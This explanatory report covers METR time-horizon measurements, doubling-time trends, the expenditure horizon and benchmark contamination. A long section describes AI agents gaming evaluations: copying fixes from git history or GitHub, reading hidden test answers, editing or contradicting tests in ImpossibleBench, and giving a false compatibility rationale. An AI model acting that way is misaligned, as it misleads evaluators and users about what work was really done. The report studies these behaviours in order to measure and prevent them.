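| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | before |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 minutes | 58 to 170 minutes | before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | before |
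| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | no reliable upper end | after |

The mistake was in the regularization, a part of the curve fitting that discourages extreme values. Regularization can matter a lot for a strong agent, because one that fails few tasks provides little evidence of where its curve crosses 50%. Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon before the correction as 870 minutes (14.5 hours). The figure of about 12 hours comes from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, published a month after the correction. Lee also gives GPT-5's horizon as three hours, so the uncorrected values for other recent models are probably somewhat too high.

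METR has published fewer comparable 80% horizons. Soon after GPT-5's release, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's first set of tasks, up from 20 minutes for both o3 and Claude Opus 4. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours. METR's task set covers four-hour tasks much better than 16-hour ones, although both horizons come from the same fitted curve.

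METR also warns that the series is not a complete record of the most capable models. It lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a published horizon.

### Fitting a doubling time

To estimate how fast horizons grow, METR takes the models that had the longest horizon when they came out. It plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line:

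log₂ H = a + d/D.

Here H is the horizon, d is the release date and a sets the height of the line. D is the doubling time, because H doubles each time log₂ H rises by 1, which takes a time D.

Comparing two models at a time shows how much the start date matters. From the first version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon grew from 3.5 to 320 minutes. That is about 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or one every 4.9 months. Starting from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 also gives about 6.5 doublings, but in 24 months, or one every 3.7 months. The horizon hardly changed during 2023, so leaving out most of that year makes growth look faster.

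METR's fits use more models, which makes them steadier, but they also depend on the start date:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the 1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

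METR describes 196 days as seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. The estimates from the two sets of tasks agree partly because both use the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not rerun on the new tasks.

The new tasks give faster growth for the later periods because they lowered the horizons of both versions of GPT-4 and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The new doubling time since 2023 is just inside the old confidence interval, but METR points out that this interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks. Since the two sets mostly overlap, we should expect their results to differ by less than the interval allows.

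All of these doubling times predate the March correction. The values for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that the correction lowered the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones. If so, the true doubling times are slightly longer.

### Whether growth has sped up

A straight line on this kind of plot means exponential growth, in which each doubling takes the same time. METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than linear growth or a hyperbolic curve, on which each doubling is quicker than the last. It rejected an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it saw no sign of slowing. Such a curve looks like an exponential until growth slows, so tiny differences in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

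That comparison used models released up to March 2025, so it cannot show whether growth has sped up since. The difference between 196 and 89 days suggests that it has. METR also found that the line since 2019 fits slightly less well with the new data, as would be expected if growth had sped up. But the faster rate is based on few models. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR had already suggested in 2025, based on six data points, that doubling might have sped up to every three to five months. The January 2026 update has only 11 record-setting models in total.

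The faster period coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Lee gives a horizon of 40 minutes for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in December 2024. GPT-4o, released seven months earlier, had a horizon of about five minutes. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of spending on computing power and developers can no longer increase it as quickly.

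*How to game the METR plot* suggests another reason to be careful with the trend. Many of the tasks near the leading models' horizons at the time were cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning problems, and AI companies train their models heavily on both. The measured horizon could therefore grow faster than the models' ability at other work, even if no company was trying to do better on METR's chart. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, which weakens the case that this training explains the growth, although the horizons in those fields vary widely in length.

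### The ceiling of Time Horizon 1.1

Most tasks in METR's original set took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Time Horizon 1.1 added longer tasks, but METR said when it released the set that the latest models already failed relatively few of them.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out a week later. The upper end of its 95% interval, 66 hours, is 13 times the lower end, compared with about three to five times for the earlier models in the table. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence of where its ability ran out.

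Even before this, a few tasks could decide a leading model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 tasks in the range that mattered, so one more success would raise an agent's success rate in that range by seven percentage points. If the rate rose by that much at every task length, the agent's horizon would grow by about 40% with a typical curve (b = 0.8). A single task has a smaller effect because the curve is also fitted to the results on all the other tasks, but a few lucky successes could still raise a model's horizon considerably.

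Growth rates calculated from models released close together are therefore almost meaningless. Akimov calculated a doubling time of 49 days from the uncorrected horizons of GPT-5.2 (394 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.6 (870 minutes), which were released 56 days apart, and saw this as a sign of a specific breakthrough at Anthropic. But after the correction, GPT-5.2's horizon was about six hours, which is inside Opus 4.6's interval. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were five hours, there would have been no growth, and if it were 66 hours, the doubling time would be about 16 days. Opus 4.6 is very probably the better model, since both attempted the same tasks, but the data do not show by how much.

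METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Faster, Please! reported in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that the model had completed some tasks that would take skilled people roughly 16 hours. The figure "at least 16 hours" marks the upper limit of METR's useful range, so we can't use it to determine how far beyond that limit the model's ability extends or to calculate a doubling time.

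Adding more long tasks is the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. All the human attempts in METR's 2025 paper took less time than that combined. The cost could be higher, because METR needs successful attempts and the people it timed failed about half the time.

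Another way to estimate horizons above the ceiling is to use scores on other tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Naam reports that, among the models METR has measured, a rise of about five points on this index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a version of the index that Anthropic calculates internally to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that the relationship between scores and horizons holds beyond the range in which METR could check it.

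### METR's update of November 2026

METR's new task set, released on 20 November, extends the scale to tasks that would take people much longer. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites the news site The Information in reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. He also reports that the length of task AI can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year.

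These two figures fit the earlier series well. Doubling GPT-5's three hours in August 2025 every 3.6 months gives about 37 hours by September 2026, close to a 40-hour week. The new doubling time is longer than the 89 days (2.9 months) METR estimated in January for models since 2024, and shorter than the 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023. The first comparison is not evidence of a slowdown, because METR changed both the tasks and the calculation between the two estimates.

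In March 2025, METR found that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. News reports of the update describe its original chart as showing a doubling every four months, which is closer to what METR later found for recent models. A reader who takes four months as the original figure will miss most of the apparent speed-up.

The working-week horizon is also less reliable than the early horizons. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, says the new long tasks are "estimated" to take people far longer than the original ones. As with the longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, errors in these estimates could distort the strongest models' horizons.

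The update also covered work that calls for judgement, on which the models did less well. On one task, they scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. On another, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, and accounts of the results are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also quotes METR's verdict that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But Faisal's article is introduced with the claim that no model cleared the bar.

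METR's own phrase is more reliable, and it contradicts that last claim, at least for the newest models. Both statements in Newsroom America's account can be true if work could meet METR's standard without being useful to its staff. In that case, the models have improved noticeably in a year but still don't produce evaluations METR would want to use.

Reinforcement learning may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of task. It works best when a program can check the answer, as in much of coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Choosing a new research direction presents both problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded on only 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in the company's own research in October.

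Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of their update that abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". One of them, Matt Putz, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A 3.6-month doubling time for tasks with checkable answers therefore shouldn't be applied to work that depends on judgement, for which METR has no comparable trend.

### How forecasts have fared

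Several people published forecasts of METR's time horizons before the new tasks came out, and these forecasts give a rough test of the different ways to extend the trend.

In early 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisited a forecast its author had made a month before. The forecast was that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The long-run trend alone implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Soon after the forecast, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, which made the forecast look too low, although the author did not take that number literally. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, it reached the top of the forecast range months before the end of 2026. So far, the faster trend since 2024 has predicted horizons better than the long-run trend.

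Forecasting worked less well when it assumed that growth would keep accelerating. Akimov extended an accelerating curve through Opus 4.6's uncorrected value and expected a horizon of 60 hours by July 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out after July, and its horizon is apparently still below 60 hours.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, also assumed that each doubling would be quicker than the last. It projected an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5 appeared in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. One commenter on tdo's post called this strong evidence against the scenario and could not see how a model with eight times that horizon would appear within the year. The commenter was right about 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours a few months later. The scenario has since moved further ahead of measured progress. By late 2026 it had AI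 systems completing software tasks that take people months, according to Naam, whereas METR's best measurement is about a week.

Some evidence from outside METR's tasks suggests acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. But Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and one company's index cannot show that the whole field sped up. The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicts has not yet appeared in METR's figures, though the prediction allows until 2027 for it to appear.

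### The expenditure horizon

A time horizon becomes unreliable once agents complete nearly all the tasks. It also doesn't account for cost, which matters to a company deciding whether to use an agent. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that addresses both problems, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the agent is the better buy only below that budget.

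The measure builds on a pattern in METR's earlier tests. Agents often make quick, cheap progress at first, but then gain less from each further dollar than people do. If an agent's improvement after spending x dollars is g(x) per cent, and people pay c dollars for each per cent, then the expenditure horizon is the budget x at which

g(x) = x/c.

This calculation has no hardest task, because a better result is always possible. The costs include human labour, computing power for experiments and running the AI model.

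METR first applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Between May 2024 and mid-2026, the volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps.

To estimate what this work cost, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain. The contributors said most of their time went into ideas that did not work. The estimate includes that time, whereas METR's human times for ordinary tasks leave out time spent on failures.

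METR then had six AI models work on the same problem independently. Each started from the volunteers' 78th record, set in March 2026, and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300:

- GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Their apparent gains turned out to be random variation in training time.
- GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster.
- Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster.

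At METR's estimated rate, people would gain about 4% for $10,000, so even the best of these agents was a poor use of the full budget. The best agent was competitive with people for roughly the first $3,000.

The expenditure horizon is very sensitive to the estimate of human cost. Suppose an agent quickly gains 1.5% and then makes no more progress. If the estimated human cost is $2,500 for each 1% gain, the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,750. If the true cost is $5,000, the horizon doubles to $7,500, and if it is $1,250, the horizon halves to $1,875.

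The starting point may also have put the agents at a disadvantage. By the 78th record, volunteers had already found many of the available improvements, and the rest were probably harder to find. If METR's $2,500 figure also reflects the cost of earlier, easier improvements, people might have had to spend more than that to beat the same record, in which case the agents' true horizons would be higher.

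The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original. He particularly praised one optimisation by GPT-5.5. His verdict is more favourable than one would expect from the expenditure horizons alone, but it concerns a single project with an exact measure of success. The test also predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and The Decoder notes that newer models could produce different results.

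## Leaked answers and exploited scorers

Benchmark scores and time horizons are based on the assumption that an agent that passed a task did the work. But the agent may already have had the answer, from the task description, the internet or its training data, or it may have satisfied the scorer without doing the task. A leaked answer is usually correct, so the stronger tests and proofs that expose wrong code will not detect the leak.

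### Solutions in the task description

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 251 patches that SWE-agent, running GPT-4, had written and that passed SWE-bench's tests. In 82 cases (32.67%), the GitHub issue or its comments already contained the solution. One sympy issue included the exact code needed to fix it. The share was almost the same among the agent's passing patches on SWE-bench Lite (18 of 54) and Verified (37 of 112).

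Aleithan and colleagues also report that the agent's score fell from 12.47% to 3.97% after the review, but leaks explain less than half of this drop. The agent had 286 recorded successes on 2,294 tasks. They removed 35 of these successes because the logs did not confirm that every test had passed, and 78 because the patch was wrong, incomplete or in a different place from the reference patch. Removing only the 82 leaks would have lowered the score by 3.6 percentage points.

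Even that may be too much. Aleithan and colleagues write that the agent received the comments, but SWE-bench normally supplies only the issue, so a solution in the comments wouldn't help the agent. Users also often suggest a fix when they report a fault, and an agent that applies it properly has done something useful, though it hasn't shown that it could find the fix itself.

SWE-bench Pro's longer task descriptions created a similar problem. Dan and colleagues found some that described the reference patch file by file or included expected values from the tests. They repaired 18 such tasks and discarded four. Their engineers rejected 26 other claims that a description leaked the answer, more than for any other type of fault, which suggests it is hard to tell a complete requirement from a hint.

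### Answers that agents find during the test

An agent that can run commands may find the answer instead of working it out. SWE-bench Pro's public containers included each project's later history, which contained the developers' fix. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), removing this history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.45% to 50.58%. GPT-5.4's score fell by 3.32 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 3.66. When the history was available, Opus 4.6 opened the fix on only 4.67% of tasks, which is less than its 6.87-point drop, so either other parts of the history helped it or some of the drop was chance.

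Internet access can matter more. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the Pro tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of them, or about two-thirds. Copying therefore added about 114 solved tasks, or 16% of the public set. Counting every copied solution as a failure would have understated the model's ability.

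Other agent benchmarks have similar leaks. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that all four of its agent benchmarks were vulnerable, through either project history or web searches for solutions. Laguna's developers removed the history, reviewed their own runs and found no significant cheating.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports how often one model appeared to exploit the test environment in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Of the model's 712 runs, 500 passed. A second language model reviewed those 500 and judged that 24 (4.8%) had exploited something in the environment, such as an expected answer left in a file. All 24 were on only ten of the 89 tasks. Counting them as failures would lower the model's score from 70.2% to 66.9%.

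### Dates as a defence against memorised answers

A model without internet access can still recall answers it learned in training, and OpenAI found that three leading models had memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified. To address this, *LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects programming-contest problems released since May 2023, and evaluators score each model only on those released after its training cutoff, the date its training data end.

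The problems' release dates can also reveal contamination. A DeepSeek model that came out just after August 2023 did much worse on problems from the site LeetCode released after that month. GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems released after its cutoff. Neither model showed a clear drop on problems from other sites.

A drop does not prove contamination, however, because later problems may be harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. Four of five leading models did better on earlier questions than on later ones, although every question was settled after the models' cutoffs. Zhang and Stadie think this is because models legitimately know more about periods close to their cutoff.

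They therefore compare the model with others whose training did not end at that date:

jump = (model's lead over the others before its cutoff) − (its lead after).

Suppose a model's pass rate falls by 15 points on problems released after its training cutoff, and other models' rates fall by 6 points on the same problems. The 6 points probably reflect harder problems, which leaves an extra drop of 9 points. On LiveCodeBench, Zhang and Stadie measured extra drops of 9.0 points for GPT-4o and 9.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each at the model's own cutoff. They found no significant extra drop for either model at the other dates they tried. This is good evidence that both models had an unfair advantage on older problems, although the estimates cover only problems released near each cutoff.

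The lack of a drop in scores after a model's training cutoff is weaker evidence that no answers leaked. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o then no longer did clearly worse on problems published after their cutoffs, although their training data had not changed. Rewording may have stopped the models from recognising the problems. If so, it makes memorised answers less useful but also hides the drop that evaluators look for.

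Date limits work only if evaluators know the model's training cutoff and have enough newer problems. By late 2026, some leading models had cutoffs as recent as June, so *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) warns that only a few months of tasks are now usable. DeepSeek, Qwen and some other developers state no cutoff in the sources the paper examined. LiveCodeBench gathered 1,055 problems in roughly two years. At that rate, three months would supply about 130 problems, and a score of 50% would have a standard error of more than four percentage points.

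A benchmark can keep adding tasks, as *SWE-rebench* (2025) does with recent GitHub issues. But according to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), adding them by hand is too expensive to sustain, and the quality of automatically collected tasks is hard to guarantee. Reviewers missed many faults in SWE-bench Verified, so quality is a serious concern.

It is also unclear how much memorisation still raises scores. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed tasks it flagged as contaminated from Verified and recalculated the results. Scores differed by 42.5% for models from 2023 and 5.2% for models from 2025. The paper attributes the smaller difference to better generalisation. That may be right, but the difference would also shrink as scores rose, even if memorisation stayed as common, because a system that solves nearly every task will get a similar score on almost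 any subset.

### Private test sets

A benchmark's developers can instead keep its tasks secret. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private, and its developers compared the tasks with 93 public datasets to look for overlap. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends using private tasks to measure how much publication has raised a model's score:

inflation gap = score on public tasks − score on comparable unpublished tasks.

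It is hard to tell whether two sets of tasks are comparable. The same paper describes a 2025 study in which models did about three times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on control tasks, and about six times as well at finding the right file. Memorisation could explain much of the gap, but so could easier tasks or better-known projects. Deng and colleagues also took SWE-bench Pro's private tasks from different projects than the public ones, so differences between the projects could affect that comparison too.

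Keeping tasks secret also causes practical problems. Evaluators have to send the tasks to whichever company runs the model, so METR requires providers of openly available models to keep no data from its private tasks, which limits its choice of provider. Outsiders also cannot audit private tasks. OpenAI could find so many faults in SWE-bench Pro because the tasks it reviewed were public.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

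When an agent exploits a scorer, evaluators have to decide how to count the run. METR (2026) faced this problem in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Time Horizon 1.1. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or found concealed code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold.

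METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find such runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. In theory, the roughly 1,000 runs in an evaluation take about a day, but with repairs, restarts and review, the process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended almost entirely on what METR did with the runs in which it had detected cheating:

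| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | the length of task the agent completes within the rules |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | the length of task it completes in runs without detected cheating |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given | the length of task on which it gets a pass by any means |

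The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that difference equals more than 16 months of progress.

An agent's success rate can depend on how we count the runs in which it cheats. Suppose an agent attempts a task six times. It passes honestly twice, fails honestly once and passes by cheating three times. Its success rate is 2/6 (33%) if we count cheating as failure, 2/3 (67%) if we discard the runs with cheating, and 5/6 (83%) if we count cheating as success.

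Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard rule, suits someone who wants to know how often the agent will deliver acceptable work. But it can understate ability, because an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task, as the model that copied from GitHub often could. Discarding the runs assumes that the agent would have succeeded as often in them as in the rest. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs will make it look too capable. Counting cheating as success measures how often the agent gets past the scorer, which is more useful to someone studying the scorer than to someone who needs the work done.

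METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Discarding runs left no data for several long tasks that would have helped locate the horizon, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on whether reviewers caught every case of cheating. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats.

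Given the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, METR did not conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead of other models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

Measuring how often agents exploit tests on ordinary tasks is hard because a reviewer has to distinguish cheating from real work. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making tasks that no honest solution could pass. They used a language model to alter the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 problems from LiveCodeBench, either changing a test so that it requires a wrong value or adding a test that contradicts an existing one.

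Agents could see and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. They were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop if a test was wrong. An agent could pass only by departing from the description or changing the tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues also checked that neither the unfixed code nor the developers' original patch could pass.

GPT-5 passed the altered tests at these rates:

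| Tasks | One wrong value | Contradictory tests |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 54% |
| LiveCodeBench | 2.9% | 1% |

On the contradictory SWE-bench tests, o3 passed 49% and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. More capable models generally passed more often, although the newer Claude models passed less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Some of the 76% may reflect honest confusion, because SWE-bench issues are often vague and an agent might take a wrong value in a test as a clarification of what the user wants. Confusion is a much less plausible explanation when two tests contradict each other, so the 54% is stronger evidence of deliberate cheating. An agent could pass these tasks only by cheating, so neither figure shows how often GPT-5 would cheat on ordinary tasks. The results also predate the 2026 models.

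### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to give clearer instructions. GPT-5 passed over 85% of the contradictory LiveCodeBench problems with a looser prompt, but only 1% when Zhong and colleagues told it to stop and report faulty tests. The stricter prompt didn't significantly change results on the original problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 still passed 54% with the strict prompt. Letting agents end the run by asking for human help reduced this to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It also slightly lowered performance on ordinary tasks. Scores obtained this way also measure how an agent behaves under careful instructions, which many users won't write.

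Hiding the tests reduced the cheating rate to nearly zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original tasks. They could no longer use the tests to check their work or to find requirements missing from the issue. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored most of this performance but prevented only the cheating that depended on editing them.

Evaluators can also restrict what an agent can access. For SWE-bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues removed the project's later history and blocked all network access except to the model itself. Some agents that could no longer download a fix then altered software outside their patch. The original scorer ran in the same container as the agent, so such changes could affect the result, and a program that edited no source code could get full marks. Dan and colleagues now apply each patch to a fresh copy of the project and run the tests there. These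 changes are a clear improvement, but an agent without internet access also loses the documentation that a developer would normally consult.

Some exploits show up only in the record of what the agent did. Language models can read these records cheaply, but they miss many cases in large projects. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the models detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one case they missed, an agent wrote code that contradicted the issue and justified it by claiming that it kept the program compatible with older versions. A human reviewer who knows the project is more likely to question such a claim, but has to read far more than the final patch to find it.

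## Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

A time horizon depends on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI systems. There are obvious exceptions. Counting the words in a long report by hand might take an hour, but a short program does it instantly. METR's original paper and several later studies have tested how far the assumption holds.

### Checks in METR's 2025 paper

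For each task, Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of the models they tested and compared the average with human time. The average success rate fell by about seven percentage points each time the human time doubled. This relationship accounted for 83% of the variation in average success rate between tasks.

The figure is high partly because the tasks range from one second to 30 hours. Nearly every model since GPT-4 answers the shortest questions (SWAA) correctly, and few models in the paper could finish an eight-hour project, so almost any measure of length would separate the shortest tasks from the longest. Readers who repeated the calculation from METR's public data without the SWAA questions got about 50%, so human time explains only about half of the variation in difficulty among tasks of a minute or more.

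To look for some of these other causes, Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for "messiness", giving one point for each of 16 features that tend to make real work harder. A task gets a point if it uses up a limited resource, such as a fixed number of guesses, and another if its environment changes while the agent works. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored more than 8, whereas they thought writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Relative to what a task's length predicted, the success rate was about eight percentage points lower for each extra point.

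AI systems improved just as fast on the messier tasks, though. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier half and the tidier half. This is reassuring about the rate of growth, but it doesn't show what happens on work messier than anything in the suite. The scores may also exaggerate the effect of messiness, because Kwa and colleagues chose features they already expected to cause AI systems trouble.

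METR also applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, using time estimates from the benchmark's annotators. Horizons again grew exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
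| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, newer version | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

Errors in the human times probably explain much of the difference. Kwa and colleagues counted every task in the "under 15 minutes" category as 3.9 minutes, but the programmers they hired averaged 33 minutes on four of these tasks. On two tasks in the "1 to 4 hours" category, the programmers' average was close to the estimate. The annotators' times therefore make weak models' horizons much too short and leave strong models' horizons roughly right, which makes growth look faster. The experiment supports the exponential trend but not a particular doubling time. It also shows that an error can greatly distort the measured growth rate if it affects short tasks more than long ones.

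On METR's own code issues, the AI systems' results fitted the outside baseliners' times better than the maintainers' much shorter ones. But the baseliners often struggled because they did not know the project's tools and statistical methods, while the AI systems were good with these and had trouble working within a large existing codebase. Because the difficulties were different, the relationship between human time and AI success seen on these few issues could change as AI systems get better at handling large projects.

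### How much the choice of curve matters

METR's March 2026 correction showed how sensitive a strong agent's horizon is to small choices in fitting the curve. The software had penalized the square of the curve's steepness, which made every curve slightly too flat. Flattening a strong agent's curve moves the point where it crosses 50% toward longer tasks, beyond most of the data. In METR's note on the correction, Alexander Barry reports that fixing the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The mistake had also made 80% horizons too short for most models.

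Barry then looked for other choices that might matter as much. One problem is that agents sometimes fail very easy tasks, even though a steep logistic curve might predict 99.9% success on a one-minute task. The fitting method scores a curve by the logarithm of the probability it gave to each result, so a failure predicted at 1 in 1,000 counts three times as heavily as one predicted at 1 in 10. A few failures on easy tasks are enough to make the method choose a flatter curve.

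To show the effect, Barry counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. This improved the agent's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. With no failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve stayed high for longer and then dropped more steeply.

Other reasonable changes also lowered Opus 4.6's horizon:

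| Calculation | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours |
| One steepness shared by all AI systems | about 8.4 hours |
| Rough adjustment for errors in human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5.3 hours |

Barry tested how well each curve predicted results on task families he had left out of the fit. The version with one steepness for all agents did best. This suggests METR has too little data to estimate a separate steepness for each agent.

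The adjustment for errors in human times is much less certain. When times are noisy, the tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose times METR overestimated, which makes the strongest agents' horizons too long. Barry estimated the size of this effect by adding more random error to the times, measuring how much the horizon grew, and extrapolating back to zero error. He could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

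The private-task result depends on a few eight-hour tasks. METR has published about 15% of its suite, including all five RE-Bench tasks. On four of those, Opus 4.5 passed between 0% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed at least 86%. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks showed no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so Barry suspects the result mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect it.

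All the values in the table are within METR's published interval of 5 to 66 hours, but every alternative is below the main estimate of 12 hours, so that estimate is probably too high. Earlier models' 50% horizons were generally less sensitive to these choices. Barry still thinks the selection of tasks creates more uncertainty than the statistics, and describes human time as a very imperfect proxy for how hard a task is for AI.

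### Estimating difficulty from the results

Kwa and colleagues assumed that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, instead estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, then compared those estimates with human time.

Item-response theory, the exam statistics that METR had adapted, makes this possible. A question that only the best pupils answer is probably hard, and a pupil who answers hard questions is probably able, so the method estimates both at once from the full record of who answered what. In the simplest version, called the Rasch model, each pupil has one ability number and each question one difficulty number, and

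log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

If p is the probability of a correct answer, the odds of success are p/(1 − p). A pupil has an even chance of answering a question correctly when its difficulty equals the pupil's ability.

Nguyen and Fithian fitted two models of this kind, with the AI systems as pupils and METR's tasks as questions. In their first model,

difficulty = f(human time),

where f is a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces joined together. The spline can be steep in some places and flat in others, but it can never go down. All 26 AI systems share the same spline, which gives it much more data than a separate curve for each agent would have.

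The second model also allows tasks of the same length to differ:

difficulty = f(human time) + effect of the task's family + effect of the task itself.

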